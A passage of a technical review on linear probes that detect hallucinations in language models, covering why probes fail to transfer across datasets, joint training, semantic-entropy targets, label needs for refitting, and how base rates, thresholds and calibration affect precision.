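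Cho and colleagues report a real case in which the angle between the weights was misleading. The directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval had a similarity of only 0.08, ignoring the sign. A TruthfulQA probe should score about 0.5 on HaluEval if the directions are unrelated, but the probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, depending on the model. A score of 0.18 means that the probe ranked 82% of the pairs the wrong way round, which is a strong but reversed relationship.

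When they refitted the probes on HaluEval, AUROC rose to 0.99. They conclude that the failure is "one of orientation, not of absence". HaluEval is weak evidence for this, because a probe may be able to score almost perfectly from the wording of the answers. But refitted probes also worked on the other datasets, including science and common-sense questions, where the transferred probes had scored only 0.39 to 0.66.

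### A test on citations

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference stops a probe from transferring. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the task fixed by comparing the parts of a single reference: title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a document's permanent identifier).

Researchers asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked each field of about 108,000 references against OpenAlex, a database of research papers. They used a language model with web search to settle unclear cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

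The researchers then trained a linear probe for each field of Qwen2.5-32B's references, using hidden states only from that field's tokens and keeping the training and test topics separate. The probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. The best layer was layer 2 of 64 for years, layer 46 for authors, and the last layer for titles.

These results fit the idea that different mistakes affect hidden states differently, but they could also occur if the probes learned a shortcut. At layer 2, a token's hidden state mainly reflects the token and its close neighbours, so the year probe may have learned which years are usually right, and the author probe may have learned which names are usually right. Neither cue would help a probe detect mistakes in the other field.

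The separation also varies between models. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral Small 24B, the probes still worked well on their own fields but transferred noticeably better to the others. This suggests that the fields share more of the signal in some models than in others.

An experiment that changed the model's neurons was also inconclusive. The researchers identified a small set of neurons associated with errors in each field and made them four times as active. Amplifying the year neurons lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points on years and 12 points on titles. The neurons could have a role in both fields, or the change could damage the model more generally, since switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points.

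### Confidence instead of correctness

A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. A probe that measures confidence will miss these errors, even when it catches many others.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated confidence from correctness by using multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They also measured output consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong:

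consistency = 1 − entropy / ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the most probable option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Researchers fine-tuned ten models with LoRA, together with a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy before answering. The questions covered general academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. On held-out topics, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy averaged 0.73. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04).

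The table gives the predictions' correlation with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency, so a negative number means that they correlated more strongly with consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | Held-out topics from the same dataset | −0.12 |
| Arithmetic | Held-out category of arithmetic | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
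| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All datasets | −0.13 |

The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications. The training data included easy additions and harder multiplications, so the models could learn how well they did on similar questions. On less familiar questions, their predictions followed consistency. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It predicted high accuracy for many of its confident mistakes.

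The pattern also held for individual questions. The further a question was in meaning from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. During training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the models first learned to track consistency. They later learned their accuracy on individual training questions, but this didn't carry over to the held-out topics. Training longer on one dataset may therefore improve a detector on that dataset but not on others.

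The probe's original position at the end of the network, next to the output probabilities from which consistency is calculated, doesn't explain the result. Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. The predictions still tracked consistency, while the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

Still, confidence can't easily explain why some probes fall to chance on new tasks, because consistency was the signal that transferred. A probe that measured confidence should do fairly well on any task where the model is usually less sure of its wrong answers. It should fail only where confident mistakes are common, as they may be on questions about popular misconceptions. Confidence better explains partial successes, such as Orgad and colleagues' transferred probes, which rarely beat a simple logit baseline.

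Some probes also detect hallucinations better than the usual uncertainty measures do. Obeso and colleagues' linear probes clearly beat the best uncertainty measure on HealthBench. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's audit, SAPLMA scored 0.75 on TruthfulQA, while the average log-probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.51. These gaps make it less likely that the probes detect only the model's confidence in its claims, but they don't rule this out, because the uncertainty measures may estimate that confidence poorly.

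Yax and colleagues' setup also differed from that of an ordinary hallucination probe. They changed the language model's weights, made predictions before the model answered, and used only multiple-choice questions. A probe that scores a finished biography has more information, including the claims themselves.

### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared signal

A probe learns whatever signal best separates the answers in its training data. Training doesn't favor signals that also work on other tasks, so the probe may rely on a strong signal specific to its training task and miss a weaker one that the tasks share.

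Suppose that hallucination shifts the hidden states in two ways on every task. One shift is the same everywhere and has a size of 1, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary variation. The other has a size of 3 and lies along a different direction for each task. The best linear probe for a task gives the shared direction a weight of 1 and the local direction a weight of 3. With independent, bell-shaped variation, the AUROCs would be:

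| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the same task | 0.99 |
| Trained on one task and tested on another | 0.59 |
| Shared direction alone, on any task | 0.76 |

The transferred probe does little better than guessing because its large local weight adds only noise on the new task. The weights of two such probes would have a cosine similarity of 0.1. A shared signal that detects hallucinations on every task could therefore exist even when probes transfer at near chance and their weights are nearly perpendicular.

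For each dataset, Azizian and colleagues also restricted the probe to combinations of the six other datasets' probes, using labels from the target dataset to find the best combination. The restricted probe did worse than an ordinary one trained on the same labels. This shows that each task has some signal of its own, but the tasks could still share a signal as well. The same result would occur in the example above, because combining the other probes can't recover the new task's local direction.

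In some cases, several directions fit the training data equally well. Two directions tied exactly in the negation example, and a small dataset creates many more ties. Regularisation selects a direction because its weights are small, but small weights are not evidence that it will transfer to a new task.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) provides some direct evidence that familiar text can hide the difference. An MLP probe was trained on TriviaQA using hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 entries, and tested on PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects. The hidden states were reduced to their main directions on TriviaQA, and the probe was retrained after each reduction.

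With a few dozen directions, the probe kept most of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA, and even with two it did better than chance. It still transferred well to PopQA with 256 directions, but transfer dropped sharply below that and disappeared with 16 or fewer. So a probe can do well on its training task while missing much of the signal that transfers. This result comes from one model and one pair of datasets, but it is a reason not to choose the number of directions using only the training task.

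A low score on a new task can also mean that the new data contains less information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) showed this with small models trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data changed, the share of variation that a probe could predict fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe captured 78% of the possible improvement over a simple baseline before the change and 82% after it, so the hidden states still held about the same share of the available information.

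For hallucination probes, the nearest equivalent to the best possible score is the AUROC of a probe refitted on the new task, which can also be low. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), SAPLMA performed poorly on factual sentences written by a language model, even when it was trained on sentences of the same kind. Choosing a better threshold didn't help significantly. If a transferred probe failed on these sentences, that would be weak evidence of a problem with transfer.

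### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment that controls both the wording and the model's confidence could distinguish between the shortcut, separate-trace and confidence explanations, because they predict different results under those conditions. It would need several tasks, with one model writing all the answers and the same layer, token position and labelling method throughout.

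1. Balance the answers so that format, length, negation and style don't predict the label. A classifier that sees only the text's surface features should score about 0.5 on each task.
2. Sample several answers to each question, and separate the questions that the model answers consistently from the rest.
3. Train a probe on all the tasks except one, and test it on the one left out. Training on several tasks makes it harder for a local direction to hide a shared one.
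4. Refit a probe on the left-out task to find out how much signal is there.

The table shows the results we would expect if each explanation were the only true one. For shortcuts, the expected results depend on the hidden states also containing a real signal that the shortcut had masked.

| Explanation | Training tasks, after balancing | New task, after balancing | New task, consistent answers only |
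|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | AUROC falls | AUROC rises | AUROC rises |
| Different traces | Stays high | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |
| Confidence | Stays fairly high | Fairly high | Near 0.5 |

A mixture of causes would give intermediate results. For example, if balancing raised AUROC on the new task from 0.50 to 0.65 but a refitted probe reached 0.85, shortcuts would explain part of the failure and separate traces might explain the rest.

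The hardest part would be collecting enough confident mistakes. If 5% of a model's consistent answers are wrong, 4,000 such answers would contain only 200 errors, and balancing their wording would leave fewer. Harder questions would produce more errors, but the researchers would have to make sure that the probe didn't learn to detect difficulty instead of errors.

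## Can one probe be made to work across tasks?

Researchers have found ways to make probes transfer better, but none that makes one probe reliable on every task. Training on several datasets at once has been the most effective of these. In one study, it raised a probe's AUROC on datasets it wasn't trained on from near chance to between 0.73 and 0.91. Refitting the probe on the new task usually works even better, and a few hundred labelled examples can be enough.

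### Why more datasets should help

A probe trained on one dataset can rely on features that predict the labels only in that dataset. Training on more datasets reduces this reliance, because each such feature helps with a smaller share of the training data.

The earlier two-shift example shows the size of the effect. Hallucination caused a shared shift of size 1 on every task and a local shift of size 3 in a different direction on each. Suppose the probe's weights are the difference between the average hallucinated and the average correct hidden state. With k training datasets of equal size, the weight on the shared direction stays at 1, while the weight on each local direction falls to 3/k. On a new task the local weights add only noise, so

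AUROC = Φ(1 / √(2(1 + 9/k)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUROC on a new task is 0.59 with one training dataset, 0.64 with three, 0.70 with ten and 0.74 with 41. It can never exceed 0.76, the score of the shared direction alone, although a probe fitted to the new task would reach 0.99.

### The first large test

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* tested this approach in 2024 with 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. The researchers trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the other eight, which covered short-answer questions, news summaries, and sentence or story completion. They used none of these three kinds of task to train the probes or choose their settings.

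The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama 2 7B instead of a layer's hidden state. The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets, where guessing would give 50%:

| Detector | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | TruthfulQA | 54.4% |
| Asking the model | None | 64.8% |
| Linear probe | 41 datasets | 69.2% |
| Difference between averages | 41 datasets | 70.5% |
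| Fine-tuned model | 41 datasets | 77.7% |
| Linear probe | All 49 datasets | 79.1% |

Training on 41 datasets raised the linear probe's accuracy by nearly 15 points compared with training on TruthfulQA alone. But the probe still scored 10 points below one that also had training examples from the test datasets. The gap was only 3 to 6 points on the three question-answering datasets, but 15 and 26 points on the two sets of summaries. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries, so part of the gap may exist because the probe trained on some of them learned to recognise GPT-4's style rather than hallucination.

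The number of datasets mattered much more than their size. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added kinds of task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the two-shift example, where the local weights shrink only when the probe is trained on more datasets.

### Joint training in *The Confidence Manifold*

Cho and colleagues tested joint training with fewer datasets but more models. Their probes had transferred poorly from TruthfulQA to science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). Scores improved when they trained each probe on three datasets, and because they tested it on a dataset left out of training, the improvement measures transfer.

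The table gives AUROC averaged over the three test datasets. The probes in the last column were refitted separately on each test dataset and used eight directions in the hidden states instead of five.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Joint training | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
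| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Joint training did almost as well as refitting for Qwen2 7B, but it still fell 0.10 to 0.14 short of refitting for Mistral and the two Llama models. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. They were the only models with fewer than a billion parameters and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could explain the small gain.

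Gains this large may not occur everywhere. The averages leave out HaluEval, where probes trained on TruthfulQA had ranked answers backwards. Mistral's transfer scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. All the answers came from the datasets, so the experiment doesn't show that joint training works on text a model writes itself.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on several datasets. The single-dataset probes were all trained on TruthfulQA, an unusual set of questions about misconceptions. Joint training added datasets that may have been more like the test data.

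*Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) suggests that one probe might be made to work across tasks. Ha and Vo trained detectors on one or two datasets and tested them on a third, using two models and six datasets. In 12 tests, training on two datasets changed AUROC by between −0.04 and +0.02 compared with training on the better of the two alone. A user can't know in advance which dataset will transfer better, and training on both at least avoids having to guess. The detectors were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so linear probes might gain more.

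Other experiments with several datasets have had mixed results. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) tested detectors that score each step of a model's reasoning, training them on all datasets but one. AUROC for its stronger detector ranged from 0.59 to 0.91, depending on the dataset left out, and a second detector scored up to 0.40 lower. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* trained a detector on two benchmarks one after the other, with and without freezing the weights the detector gave to each layer. This reduced the loss on new benchmarks only in some cases.

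### Predicting disagreement instead of correctness

Another approach changes the labels. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answers to the same question would disagree with each other. They made each label in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to a question, with enough randomness for the model to vary its answer.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. A second language model checks whether each answer implies the other.
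3. Calculate the semantic entropy from the share p of answers in each group: −Σ p ln p.
4. Label the entropy "high" or "low", using the cut-off that makes the values within each class as similar as possible.

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of seven, two and one matching answers, it is 0.80. If all ten differ, it is 2.30.

The probe then learns to predict this label from the hidden state of a single answer, or even from the hidden state at the last token of the question. Nobody has to check whether the answers are right, so any suitable set of questions can provide training data. The extra sampling is needed only during training.

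On familiar data, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unfamiliar tasks, they outperformed the correctness-trained probes in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC. Computing semantic entropy directly from ten new answers still worked better than using these probes.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that disagreement among a model's answers is easier to predict than correctness because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world and on labels that may be wrong. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that predictions of accuracy followed consistency on unfamiliar questions. Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe also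 fell, although the probe's training data had no such passages.

It is unclear how much the better transfer depended on the choice of training datasets. The paper's text describes training on one dataset and testing on the others, but a figure caption describes training on all except the one tested. If the text is right, training on several datasets together might have helped the correctness probes transfer equally well.

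A probe trained on entropy labels can also learn shortcuts. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have so few possible answers. Kossen and colleagues point out that a probe can therefore predict entropy well on BioASQ just by recognising the type of question.

### Where entropy fails as a target

Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss a mistake that the model repeats every time. Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy, computed from five answers, had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA across four models. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained on correctness did well.

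The better signal also depends on the model. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared sampled semantic entropy with a linear correctness probe on TriviaQA. The probe's training data also came from TriviaQA, and it predicted correctness before the model answered.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
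| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Qwen3 often gave the same answer every time, so many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero. The correctness probe gave these answers different scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier. Across the four models, the correlation between entropy and the probe's score was only 0.34 to 0.54, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. Phillips and colleagues combined them with a two-input logistic regression, which usually did better than entropy alone. They didn't test the combination on unfamiliar datasets, where the correctness probe might add little.

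Other comparisons don't settle which training target transfers better. On RAGTruth, earlier results cited by Rathmayr and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.809 for semantic entropy probes and 0.803 for SAPLMA, but these scores are on familiar text, so they don't measure transfer. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark, trains its "Semantic Entropy Probe" on correctness labels, so its results don't measure how well entropy works as a training target.

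A related idea is to change the loss. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) adds a constraint based on stability and trains on perturbed data. Its probes trained on TriviaQA scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower on two other question sets than probes trained on those sets. This result would show that the constraint improves transfer only if an ordinary probe lost more in the same test.

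### Adding features that mean the same on every dataset

Uncertainty can also be an input to the probe instead of its target. Ha and Vo appended a few uncertainty measures to the 4,096 entries of a hidden state from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short answers, they used the average and maximum entropy and negative log-probability across the answer's tokens. These measures have the same meaning on every dataset, while the relation between a hidden-state entry and correctness may change between datasets.

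The table gives AUROC for some of the transfers with Llama 2 7B. RACE tests reading comprehension, while SWAG and Winogrande test common sense.

| Training data | Test data | Hidden state only | With added features | Hidden state, trained on test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.798 |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.777 |
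| MMLU | RACE | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.746 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.534 | 0.514 | 0.776 |
| SWAG | MMLU | 0.547 | 0.522 | 0.718 |

The added features nearly closed the gap to a detector trained on the test dataset for transfers between TriviaQA and SQuAD, but closed little of it on Winogrande. AUROC rose in 32 of 36 transfers across both models, including all 18 with short answers. All four drops involved Llama 2 and SWAG.

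Ha and Vo's explanation is that the detector sometimes gives the added features too little weight. When they measured how much each input changed the predictions, the added features had the largest effect on most datasets, but the hidden-state entries mattered more with Llama 2 on SWAG. Keeping only the 300 hidden-state entries most correlated with the labels gave the added features more influence but didn't consistently improve transfer.

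This explanation doesn't fit all the failures. In three of the four drops, SWAG was the test dataset and the detector had trained on MMLU, RACE or both, where the added features had a large influence. A simpler possibility is that Llama 2's option probabilities contain little information about whether its answers on SWAG are right. That would also explain why a detector trained on SWAG gave them little weight.

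All 36 transfers kept the same answer format, because the two formats use different features. Ha and Vo also don't report how well the added features perform without the hidden state, so the uncertainty measures might account for most of the performance on new data.

*TriLens* (2026) relies more heavily on uncertainty. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the hidden states at earlier layers, to get a next-token distribution for each layer. The probe's inputs are the entropies of these distributions. Across 12 transfers between four benchmarks, *TriLens* averaged an AUROC of 0.848 and always scored above 0.79, while SAPLMA averaged 0.678. On familiar data, *TriLens* averaged 0.907 and SAPLMA averaged 0.778.

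This strong transfer result suggests that entropies may carry over better than raw hidden states. But one of the four benchmarks is HaluEval, where the style of the answers can reveal the label. A harder test would include questions that models often get wrong with high confidence.

### Is there a single direction of truth?

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Single Direction of Truth* that one direction in a model's hidden states separates text supported by its source from unsupported text, and that this direction transfers between datasets. If so, a probe that found it wouldn't need refitting for each new dataset. They gave observer models, mainly Gemma 2, a source text followed by a continuation, then applied a linear probe to the hidden state at the final full stop.

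They tested this on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. A GPT-4.1 model replaced a sentence in each summary with either a supported sentence or one containing an invented detail. They also built ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning. For example, a bald man might go for a haircut. Probes trained on each dataset had F1 scores of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail, 0.97 on XSum and 0.75 on ContraTales.

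O'Neill and colleagues' evidence for transfer is much narrower than their title suggests. A probe trained on one news dataset lost little accuracy on the other, while the F1 of a word-overlap measure fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when it was moved from CNN/Daily Mail to XSum. But both datasets contain news, and the same kind of model generated their hallucinations using the same instructions. O'Neill and colleagues don't report testing a news-trained probe on ContraTales. They also acknowledge that the detector may perform worse on natural hallucinations than on artificial ones.

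They also added the direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B while it wrote summaries. The strongest push towards hallucination raised the share of summaries with a hallucination to 86%. With the strongest push the other way, the share was 35%, but 84% of those summaries contained repetition. When they ran the probe on a million passages of general text, repetitive passages also got the lowest scores.

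The direction may therefore partly separate repeated material from new material. That would help with news summaries, where repeating the source is usually safe, but much less with answers that have no source. The probe can't be simply matching words, because it did better than word overlap on all three datasets.

Tests on more varied data are evidence against a single direction that works everywhere. The observer probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on RAGTruth lost accuracy on HaluEval's summaries, and Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes failed on HaluEval altogether. But joint training results make a weaker shared direction plausible. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, the probes that transferred between question-answering datasets relied on only partly overlapping sets of neurons. The evidence is more consistent with a weak shared signal alongside strong task-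 or dataset-specific ones than with a single sufficient direction.

### How many labels does refitting need?

Refitting avoids the search for a universal probe, but requires labels from the new task. Cho and colleagues measured how many on TruthfulQA, using their method of comparing each answer with the average correct and incorrect ones. The table gives its AUROC:

| Labelled answers | GPT-2 | Qwen2 7B |
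|---|---|---|
| 10 | not reported | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 400 | not reported | 0.91 |

Cho and colleagues say that 25 labels recover 90% of GPT-2's full-data AUROC of about 0.77. But guessing scores 0.5, so 25 labels recover only about 70% of the improvement over guessing. The result also varied by about 0.05 between runs. For Qwen2 7B, 100 labels recover nearly 90% of the improvement, so 100 to 400 labels is a more realistic target than 25.

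In practice, the number of answers to check may be larger, because the Qwen2 experiment used equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If 10% of a model's answers are hallucinated, someone would have to check about 500 to find the 50 hallucinated ones needed for a balanced set of 100. But 500 automatic checks would cost only about $3.30 at the price Han and colleagues paid for fact-checking claims.

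Limiting a probe to a few directions helps when labels are scarce, and it can also help when the new task has no labels. In Cho and colleagues' tests, limiting a TruthfulQA probe for Qwen2 7B to five directions chosen using the labels raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER. Transfer to PopQA collapsed with few directions in the earlier experiment, but those directions were chosen without using the labels.

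O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned the observer on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings, then refitted the probe on labelled examples. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89 for Gemma 2 9B. The fine-tuning needed no examples of hallucination, but it did need endings known to be correct. If any of those endings were also in the test data, the observer could have recognised them, inflating the measured gain.

A larger dataset from another task is unlikely to replace this labelling. In the earlier comparison by Rathmayr and colleagues, probes trained on 15,090 matching responses worked better than probes trained on 7 to 28 times as many trivia-style answers, although the two sets of probes differed in more than their training data.

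## What must be checked before a probe is used on new text?

Anyone using a probe on new text should first check both its ranking and its threshold on labelled examples of that text. A probe can still rank hallucinated items above correct ones when most of the items it flags are correct, either because hallucinations are rarer in the new text or because the probe's scores have shifted. The final check should use examples that nobody used to fit the probe or choose its settings.

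### The same probe at different base rates

Suppose a probe catches 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct items, which is roughly how Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes performed on long answers. Precision is the share of flags that are right. For a base rate b,

precision = 0.7b / (0.7b + 0.1(1 − b))

The F1 score combines precision with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

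The table shows what happens in 1,000 items:

| Base rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 245 of 350 | 65 | 79% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 90 | 44% | 0.54 |
| 2% | 14 of 20 | 98 | 12.5% | 0.21 |

The probe ranks equally well in all three rows, but at a base rate of 2%, seven of every eight flags are false alarms.

This helps explain why the F1 of Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe fell from 0.76 on the whole RAGTruth test set to about 0.40 on the two generators with base rates near 10%. In the table, reducing the base rate from 35% to 10% lowers F1 by 0.20, so the base rate probably explains more than half of the probe's drop of about 0.36. On the whole test set, the default threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 within 0.006 of the best possible at any threshold.

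A new generator can therefore cause problems even if it barely changes the ranking. In the same test set, the share of hallucinated responses ranges from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a more extreme example, for a detector that isn't a hallucination probe. The detector's precision was 100% and 91% on two collections where 100% and 82% of the items were positive. On a third collection, where only 10.5% of the items were positive, its precision was 18.3%, far below the 95.5% average of the first two. A calculation from recall, false positive rate and base rate predicted 17.7%. The 100% score was meaningless, because no flag can be wrong in a collection that contains only positives.

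The calculation needs an estimate of the new base rate, which can be made by labelling a random sample of the new text. If 20 of 200 sampled items are hallucinated, the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. At those rates, the probe in the table would have a precision between 31% and 53%.

### When the scores shift

The best threshold can also change when the base rate stays the same. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles. They trained linear probes on the textbook style and tested them on held-out questions in all four styles. Half the answers in every test were correct.

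These probes estimate the chance that an answer is correct, so the system accepts answers that score above the cutoff. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B:

| Style | AUROC | Best cutoff | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.97 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

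The best cutoffs differ widely, but moving the cutoff raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Those gains are optimistic because Mishra and colleagues chose each cutoff using the same answers they scored. Most of the loss on the other styles came from worse ranking, which changing the cutoff cannot fix.

The cutoffs vary so much partly because many scores are close to 0 or 1, which overfitting could explain. The probe had 4,096 weights and was trained on 800 answers with the default regularisation strength, so it could probably separate those answers perfectly and give them extreme scores.

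### Calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration, which is how closely scores match actual frequencies. Items are grouped into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's average score and its actual share of hallucinations, weighted by the number of items in the bin. If 60 of 100 items with scores near 0.9 are hallucinated, that bin has a gap of about 0.30.

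If the scores are calibrated, users can set a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a hallucination is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag items that score above 1/(1 + k). For k = 4, the threshold is 0.2.

Platt scaling is a simple way to recalibrate a probe:

new probability = sigmoid(a × raw score + c)

The raw score is the probe's output before the sigmoid, and a labelled sample determines the scale a and the offset c. Temperature scaling adjusts only a, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that c is the one degree of freedom the method lacks. Without c, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct for a new base rate. If the base rate falls from 35% to 10% and nothing else changes, the right correction is to subtract 1.58 from every raw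 score, which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.17.

Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking of answers as long as the slope a is positive. For one question about p-values, Mishra and colleagues' probe gave the wrong answer a 1.000 chance of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme, but the wrong answer still has the higher score.

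Across four models and four styles, Platt scaling reduced the probes' average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps instead of a smooth curve, reduced it only to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues think it overfitted the small calibration sample. The final test also used only about 100 answers. With ten answers in each of ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have a measured ECE of about 0.10, so much of the 0.135 left after Platt scaling may be noise.

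Rathmayr and colleagues' probes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.073 to 0.088 on the RAGTruth test set without recalibration, though it reached 0.121 on single tasks. These probes had far more training data and stronger control of overfitting. Averaging the best probe's scores with those of LettuceDetect, a detector fine-tuned to find unsupported spans, lowered the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.037.

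### How many labels does a new threshold need?

A few labels can sometimes correct a badly placed threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector of alignment failures that isn't a probe, and found that ten labelled items were enough to recover most of the F1 lost to a poor threshold. On four benchmarks, the detector ranked items very well (AUROC of 0.963) but had an F1 of only 0.535 at the default threshold because it flagged too few items. Fitting a threshold didn't help on four benchmarks with only 7 to 27 negative items. Between 70% and 94% of their items were positive, so flagging everything already gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.97.

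Hallucination data usually has the opposite imbalance. At a base rate of 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten random items contain no hallucination at all. It is safer to set the threshold using the correct items, which are plentiful:

1. Label 200 random items from the new text. About 180 will be correct.
2. Choose the highest false positive rate that users will accept, such as 10%.
3. Set the threshold so that 18 of the 180 correct items score above it.
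4. Measure recall on the 20 hallucinated items.

The false positive rate on later text will probably be between 6% and 14%. Recall is much less certain. If the probe's true recall is 70%, a sample of 20 hallucinations could easily give any figure from 50% to 90%. Estimating recall to within 10 points takes about 80 hallucinated items, or 800 labelled items in total. A sample of that size would also be enough to refit the probe.

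### What a threshold costs in practice

Obeso and colleagues tested using a probe to stop a model from answering factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They used LoRA probes with a strong KL penalty. If any token scored above the threshold, the system stopped writing and said it didn't know.

Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong answers therefore fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell, from about 212 to 96. The same calculation for all five models gives:

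| Model | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87% | 71% |

Obeso and colleagues conclude that meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removes about half of the correct answers, which makes the method impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness. Even then, about half of the answers the 70B model still gave were wrong.

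The base rate of wrong answers also matters. Without the probe, 72% of the 70B model's answers were wrong, so about 80% of the answers the probe stopped were wrong, even though it also stopped more than half of the right ones. On easier questions, a probe with the same false positive rate would mostly stop right answers. A higher threshold would keep more right answers but let more wrong ones through.

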